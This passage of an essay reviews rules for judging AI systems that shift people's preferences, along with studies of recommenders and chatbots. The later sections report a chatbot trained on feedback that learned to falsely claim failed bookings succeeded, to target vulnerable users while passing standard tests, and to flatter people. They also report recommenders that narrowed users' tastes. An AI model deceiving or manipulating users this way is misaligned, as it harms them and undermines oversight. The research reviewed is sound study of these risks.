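A stricter rule returns to real-time preferences but requires every possible sequence of preferences to keep the probability it would have had if the system had done nothing. This rules out manufactured stages, so Derek's assistant has to leave him alone.

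The ban also stops the system from improving anyone's preferences. It couldn't make a bored pupil curious or help an addict stop wanting a drug. A social media feed influences people's hobbies and politics whatever it shows them, so almost any choice of content might break the ban. In most of the paper's examples, the ban allows only inaction. Taken literally, it would even forbid curing a fatal illness, because the patient would then have preferences in years when she would otherwise have been dead.

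It is also hard to say what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as doing nothing, because they expect a site that ranks items by votes to show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If they had counted showing clickbait as doing nothing, the ban would have required the system to leave its users disillusioned.

### Looking one step ahead

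An optimizer that considers only the next step avoids slow forms of manipulation but can still gain from clickbait. It also can't learn to teach a language or pursue any other benefit that takes time to appear.

A system may optimize over a longer period than its designers think. A recommender can predict how much longer the user will watch in that session after each video it could show next, then choose the video with the highest prediction. It makes one choice at a time, but its developers keep retraining it on sessions its earlier choices produced. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process leads to the same policy as planning the whole session. They note that YouTube was optimizing session watch time in 2016, though real recommenders are messier than their argument assumes.

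### One privileged set of preferences

The designers could instead choose one set of preferences as correct and judge everything by it. An optimizer could no longer gain by producing new stages, but somebody has to make the choice. If the designers chose Derek's ambition, the assistant would again make him miserable.

Bob's example and Diana's have the same numbers, so a rule that uses only how much each stage likes each action must treat them the same way. Someone who thinks a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana to exercise would need a rule that also uses other information.

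Some philosophers and AI researchers would use the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, proposed asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can put a person in that condition and ask her, so an optimizer would have to infer the answer from how she behaves now. Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that behaviour alone can't, in general, separate what people want from their mistakes in pursuing it. An optimizer free to choose among the possible interpretations could pick the one easiest to satisfy.

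### A veto for every possible self

The unanimity rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, doesn't require anyone to choose a correct set of preferences. It has two steps:

1. Consider every set of preferences the person could come to have under some policy. Allow a policy only if each of those sets rates the expected result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing.
2. Among the allowed policies, choose an efficient one. A policy is efficient if no other allowed policy is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one.

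Pettigrew suggested a similar test for nudges, in which people must approve of a nudge both before and after it. The unanimity rule extends this test to long series of actions and to selves who never exist.

The rule prevents an optimizer from outvoting the original person. The woman who rates the altered life at −5 can still veto it, however many contented stages the optimizer could produce. The rule also needs no common scale, because ratings are compared only within each set of preferences.

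A rule about which preferences count can block influence that the real-time objective favours but the person would reject whether or not they had been influenced. In one example, a person rates each step of inaction at 5 and each step of influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. They prefer inaction in both cases. But when each step is scored by the person's preferences at that time, ten steps of inaction score 50, while nine steps of influence followed by one of inaction score 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185.

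In four of the paper's examples, the rules make the following choices for people whom the system has not yet influenced.

| Preferences that count | Show Bob conspiracies? | Make Derek a poet? | News or clickbait? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those held at each step | Yes | No | News, then clickbait at the last step | Yes |
| Those held at the start | No | Yes | Clickbait | No |
| Those held at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | News | Yes |
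| Those on the natural course | No | Yes | Clickbait | No |
| Those held at each step, with no departure from the natural course | No | No | News | No |
| Those held now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Clickbait | No |
| All possible ones, unanimously | No | No | News | No |

The unanimity rule does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then prefer it to the other, but would still prefer either career to remaining stuck. The rule therefore allows the system to choose either one.

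Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that the person ends up satisfied. The rule also allows the system to make the thirsty man anxious, because each of his possible selves rates drinking two units at least as highly as drinking one. His rating of his situation would still fall from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

More often the rule permits nothing, because a single possible self can block an action. A more powerful optimizer would face more potential vetoes because it could produce more kinds of people. Suppose it could cure a woman's migraines, but could also turn her into someone who valued them as a test of character. That possible self would veto the cure, even if the optimizer never intended to produce her.

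Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always passes the test, so the rule would probably often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is too cautious for many purposes. They add that if a system can't do anything that is clearly good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

However, the rule can permit too much when inaction is very bad. Suppose that a woman will die if the optimizer does nothing, and that her present self and the addict she could become would both rate that outcome at 0.

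| Policy | Her present self's rating | The addict's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cure her | 8 | 4 |
| Cure her and make her an addict | 3 | 10 |

Both selves prefer either treatment to death, and neither treatment is better by both sets of ratings, so both are allowed and efficient. Carroll and colleagues break such ties at random, and suggest that a fair way of dividing the gains might be better. Adding the ratings would settle the tie in favor of addiction, 13 to 12, but would again require a common scale.

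### Giving no credit for new preferences

Some philosophers think we gain nothing by creating a preference and then satisfying it. Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. He thinks we have done her no good. His view, called antifrustrationism, is that a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than having no preference.

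Peter Singer has compared this idea to a ledger. Creating a preference records a debt, and satisfying it cancels the debt, so the balance can never rise above zero.

A distinction in Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* helps explain the appeal of this view. A desire theory can assign value either to the thing a person wants or to the fact that her want is satisfied. Someone who wants Venice to be saved usually cares about Venice, not about adding another satisfied want to the world. Creating wants in order to satisfy them seems sensible only if satisfied wants are valuable in themselves.

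Antifrustrationism handles Parfit's addict well. Her morning desires for the drug add nothing, however strong, and only her frustrated wish to be cured counts. Lois's wish not to be eaten by a dinosaur also adds nothing.

But an optimizer that minimizes frustration can gain by removing preferences. Suppose complete satisfaction is 10, so a year at 9 contains 1 unit of frustration. The woman with ten years at 9 and thirty at 5 has (10 × 1) + (30 × 5) = 160 units. If the optimizer spends two years changing what she wants, with her satisfaction at 2, and then gives her thirty-eight years at 9, she has (2 × 8) + (38 × 1) = 54. Satisfaction in the manufactured stage earns no credit, but the change still lowers total frustration because it replaces a stage with harder ambitions.

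A defender could count her lost ambitions as frustrated for the rest of her life. But then anyone's outgrown childhood dream would still count as frustrated in old age, and Parfit would still have a reason to write poetry long after he stopped wanting to.

The main objection is that the view makes creating any preference neutral at best. If we add and subtract, running contributed 2 to the life of the woman who finished her marathon too slowly. On this view it contributed −3, the intensity of her frustrated wish for a faster time, so she should not have run. The view also implies that Roshni's grandmother did her no good by giving her a love of poetry and then giving her poems, unless this served some wish that Roshni already had.

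Singer saw that the ledger has the same implication for having children. Even a very happy child will have some unmet desires, so her life will leave a small debt. Many people find it very hard to believe that this counts against having her.

The designers could deny credit only to preferences that the optimizer produces. The runner's preference would still count, because she took up the sport on her own. But an AI tutor that taught someone to love running would still get no credit for it. The designers would also need to know the natural course to decide which preferences the optimizer had produced.

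### How a life feels to the person living it

Bykvist's criterion from *Prudence for Changing Selves* judges each possible life by how a person would feel about it while living it. This gives a better answer for Derek than his initial preferences do, because he would rate a poet's life at −10 while living it.

Bykvist's criterion also blocks one way of making a manufactured stage look good. Suppose the optimizer makes the altered woman despise her old life and rate it at −20. Since she rates her new life at 9, she now sees the change as a 29-point improvement. Under the criterion, the −20 doesn't count because she is no longer living her old life. The relevant comparison is between the 9 and the 6 she would have given her old life while living it.

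The altered life still wins by 3, just as the complacency pill would win. Bykvist writes about prudent choices people make for themselves. Carroll and colleagues point out that his approach assumes we can trust what future selves think of their lives.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran say that preventing all influence is neither possible nor desirable. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One of these limits, which they call bounded influence, compares the person with a baseline.

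Let Δₜ be the distance between the preferences she is expected to have at time t with the system and those she would be expected to have at that time under the baseline. The designers choose two numbers, B and δ, and the system must satisfy two conditions:

- The total Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T, where T is the final time, is no more than B.
- At every time t, Δₜ is no more than δ.

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 represents a woman's preferences, δ is 0.3, and B is 2. An optimizer that moves that number by 0.1 a year has to stop after three years. This closes the loophole that connectedness weights left open, because the rule measures how far each step takes her from the baseline, not from the previous step.

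The limit on the total has the odd effect of eventually forcing her back to the baseline. If she stays 0.3 from the baseline, the total reaches 1.8 after seven years. She must then be within 0.2 of the baseline in the eighth year, and if she uses all of that, she must be exactly on it from the ninth. A system that had given her a love of music would therefore have to take it away. A planner that foresaw this might wait until she was old to change her, since a late change adds less to the total.

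Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but a sudden jump of 0.3 would satisfy it. Their formula also compares only expected preferences. Suppose the woman would otherwise be at 0.5, and the optimizer tosses a coin to decide whether to make her a fanatic at 0 or at 1. Her expected preference is still 0.5, so Δ is zero. The designers could fix this by comparing the probabilities of all possible outcomes, as the ban on departing from the natural course does.

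Kanwal and Tran add other constraints that could catch some of what this one misses:

- **Coherence.** The system must not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. An optimizer could meet this condition by removing the value that causes the conflict, such as a worker's wish to see more of her family.
- **Endorsement.** The person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she judges it by her preferences at the end. Used alone, this invites the same manipulation as counting only final preferences.
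- **Accuracy.** The system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. It would not protect someone whose values the optimizer changed without misleading her about any fact.
- **Keeping options open.** The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

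These constraints work better together than separately. Bounded influence, for instance, would limit how far an optimizer could go to produce a final stage that endorsed its actions. But Kanwal and Tran present the constraints only as a sketch and do not specify the limits or how to measure distance.

They also leave open what the baseline should be. They suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, what a human tutor would have done. They concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when people are already on a harmful course. An addict may naturally become more addicted, and a girl whose family has taught her to obey may naturally grow into an obedient woman. A tight limit would then preserve the effects of earlier harm.

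Whoever chooses the baseline decides how much influence goes uncounted. If a company used the previous year's version of its own product as the baseline, it could move people by 0.1 each year and report a distance of 0.1 every time, even though it would have moved them from 0 to 1 after ten years.

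## Do people's preferences and AI systems behave as these problems assume?

Pettigrew invented Aneri's change from 2 to 18, and Bob's conversion is also invented. Such cases matter in practice only if people's preferences really change, AI systems can change them, and systems trained to please people learn to do so.

Experiments on these questions can find that people want something different, that they act differently, or that they approve of something because they are mistaken about it. Only a change in what people want bears directly on how to combine the preferences a person has at different times. People may act differently just because they have learned a new fact. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flight booking without knowing that it failed still doesn't have a flight. As with Parfit's deceived man, her preference is no better satisfied than before, although the system's rating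 has gone up.

### How steady are people's answers?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart and contained 60 choices each. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the details reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs.

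When people chose between the same two options repeatedly, they departed from their more frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who answered ten repeats by tossing a coin would do so about 38 per cent of the time. The 6 to 20 per cent range includes repeats within one sitting and repeats on different days, so it mixes changes of mind over a few minutes with changes over a week.

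People changed their answers more often when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other, and when they seemed to weigh many facts at once. Keswani and colleagues take this to suggest that the changes aren't just random. But noise would produce much the same pattern, because a person who finds two patients almost equally deserving could switch for the slightest reason.

A second test gives better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often the person's models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12). If the only cause were constant noise, the models would disagree as much after two days as after eight.

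The researchers also grouped participants by how steady their answers and their models were. The 147 people who were relatively steady on both measures tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which may have been because they were working out what mattered to them or because they were tired and taking short cuts. The 153 who were unsteady on both greatly changed the importance they gave to different facts, which could reflect rethinking or carelessness. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a particular person changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

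Instability also makes it harder for an AI system to learn what people want. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for the unsteady group than for the steady one. Noise could explain that gap, because random answers are hard to predict. But in three of four tests, the networks' errors for the unsteady group grew as they predicted answers further from the session they had learned from. This suggests some of these people's preferences were changing.

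The study therefore shows that participants' answers changed and that some participants' preferences probably did too. Their situation was very different from Aneri's, because they were judging strangers over about a week and didn't have to live with the results. But the study does raise a problem for rules based on the natural course. If people often change their answers with no optimizer involved, designers can't treat every changed answer as a sign of influence, and they could easily miss an optimizer's small effects.

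### Do conversations with AI change what people want?

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI for discussing personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

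Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI: before, after | Would choose a human: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

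Every group in the trial used AI, so the comparison between topics is more informative than the overall rise. People who spent the month on non-personal topics also became familiar with ChatGPT, but their preferences hardly changed.

The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and many of the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to drop out. Shi and colleagues also relied on what people said they would choose and didn't track whom they actually turned to.

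This may be only an apparent change of preference, like the switch from lemon sorbet to chocolate ice cream. People may have wanted support all along and simply learned that an AI could provide it. Two shorter experiments in the same paper suggest this. In them, 944 people described an emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, even if they had asked for a human. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of them chose an AI for future conversations of this kind, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger.

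Another trial tested the effect of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot, which agreed with people in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged people in the third. The fourth group had no chatbot.

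Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70), although the study found no significant difference in how much time they spent with others.

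This result compares groups and doesn't show how far any individual moved. The opening survey asked about AI chatbots in general, but the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which people were considering something unwise, because flattery was most likely to matter there.

An optimizer's score can leave out harm to people's social lives. Participants found the agreeable chatbot more helpful and felt better after talking to it. A system that scored only those conversations would record a success, even though its users had become less content with the people around them.

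*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice each day. One version used the person's earlier conversations, another used their survey answers, and a third had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Seeking advice from the chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from humans. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who went without one.

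There is also evidence of changes in behaviour and belief. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. These self-reports suggest that people's behaviour changed, but not necessarily their preferences, since a person can follow advice on how to get something they already wanted.

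Tomašev and colleagues cite research by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is almost Bob's story in reverse, but the researchers measured beliefs rather than preferences.

The three trials took their final measurements when the conversations ended, so they don't show whether the shifts in preference lasted. They also don't measure how strongly an assistant pulls a person's values towards its picture of her, a figure that Tomašev and colleagues' model of lock-in has to assume.

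### Do systems learn to change people?

Before leading the 2024 paper about Bob and Diana, Micah Carroll studied this question with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The paper modeled users as gradually adopting tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with some tastes also made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

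One recommender considered only the user's next choice, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. Because the users were artificial, the researchers could score what each recommender showed them by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had if items were recommended at random, which approximates how their preferences would change naturally.

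| Preferences used for scoring | Next choice only | Long-term | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Held at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| On the natural course | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best by the users' current preferences and worst by the other two sets. It had pushed users towards a narrow range of tastes, away from where they would have drifted with random recommendations. This fits Theorem 1 of the later paper, under which influence can be worthwhile if the horizon is long enough. The recommender that looked only at the next choice pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

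The penalty in the last column adds the scores for the initial and natural preferences to the recommender's objective, with equal weight. This lowers engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the unpenalized long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company might be unwilling to accept it.

Designers of a real recommender would have to infer preferences from users' choices. When the researchers tried this, the penalty still worked well, but the inferred preferences made the unpenalized recommender look better than it was. Its estimated score by the users' initial preferences was 1.28, but its true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, so they could help designers choose between systems even if they underestimated the harm.

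Users' preferences did change in this experiment, but the researchers had designed those users to be changeable. They also chose the conditions so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The result shows that a system can learn to do this, but it doesn't show how often real systems do.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a chatbot to earn positive feedback from users played by other language models. What the model learned varied with the users' circumstances.

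| The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Can't see that a booking has failed | Claim that it succeeded, or discourage the trip | Mistaken approval |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user tries it more often | Changed behaviour |
| Badly wants to do something harmful | Encourage it | Approval of support for an existing desire |
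| Has a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme it is | Approval of agreement with an existing opinion |

In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful desires. The chatbot learned to identify these users from information about their backgrounds and behaved well with everyone else. After this training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

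The researchers tried to prevent such behaviour by mixing examples of safe conduct into the training, but this had little effect. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about it, which was harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

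None of these experiments measured whether users came to want something different. The training mostly covered one or two exchanges, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to increase the harm much. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a chatbot would create a manufactured stage. They do show that a system rewarded for approval may learn to deceive people without making the world any closer to what they want. This problem arises before any preferences are combined, because the sums and averages in the earlier examples assume that the optimizer measures satisfaction correctly.

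Some evidence from real people supports parts of this picture. Williams and colleagues mention a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval led language models to mislead the people evaluating their answers, which is another case of mistaken approval. In a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training a system on such choices would reward it for flattering people.

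Shi and colleagues found a possible link between that incentive and changed preferences. In their month-long trial, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely at the end to choose an AI for personal matters, even after accounting for their earlier preference. This correlation doesn't show that validation changed their preferences, because people who were already warming to the chatbot may have drawn more validation from it.

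These human trials studied how chatbots affect people, not whether a system learns to change people's preferences because doing so raises its score. To test that directly, researchers would have to keep training a system on real users' approval while measuring what those users want. Williams and colleagues decided against using real users in their experiments because it would have been very costly and might have been unethical.
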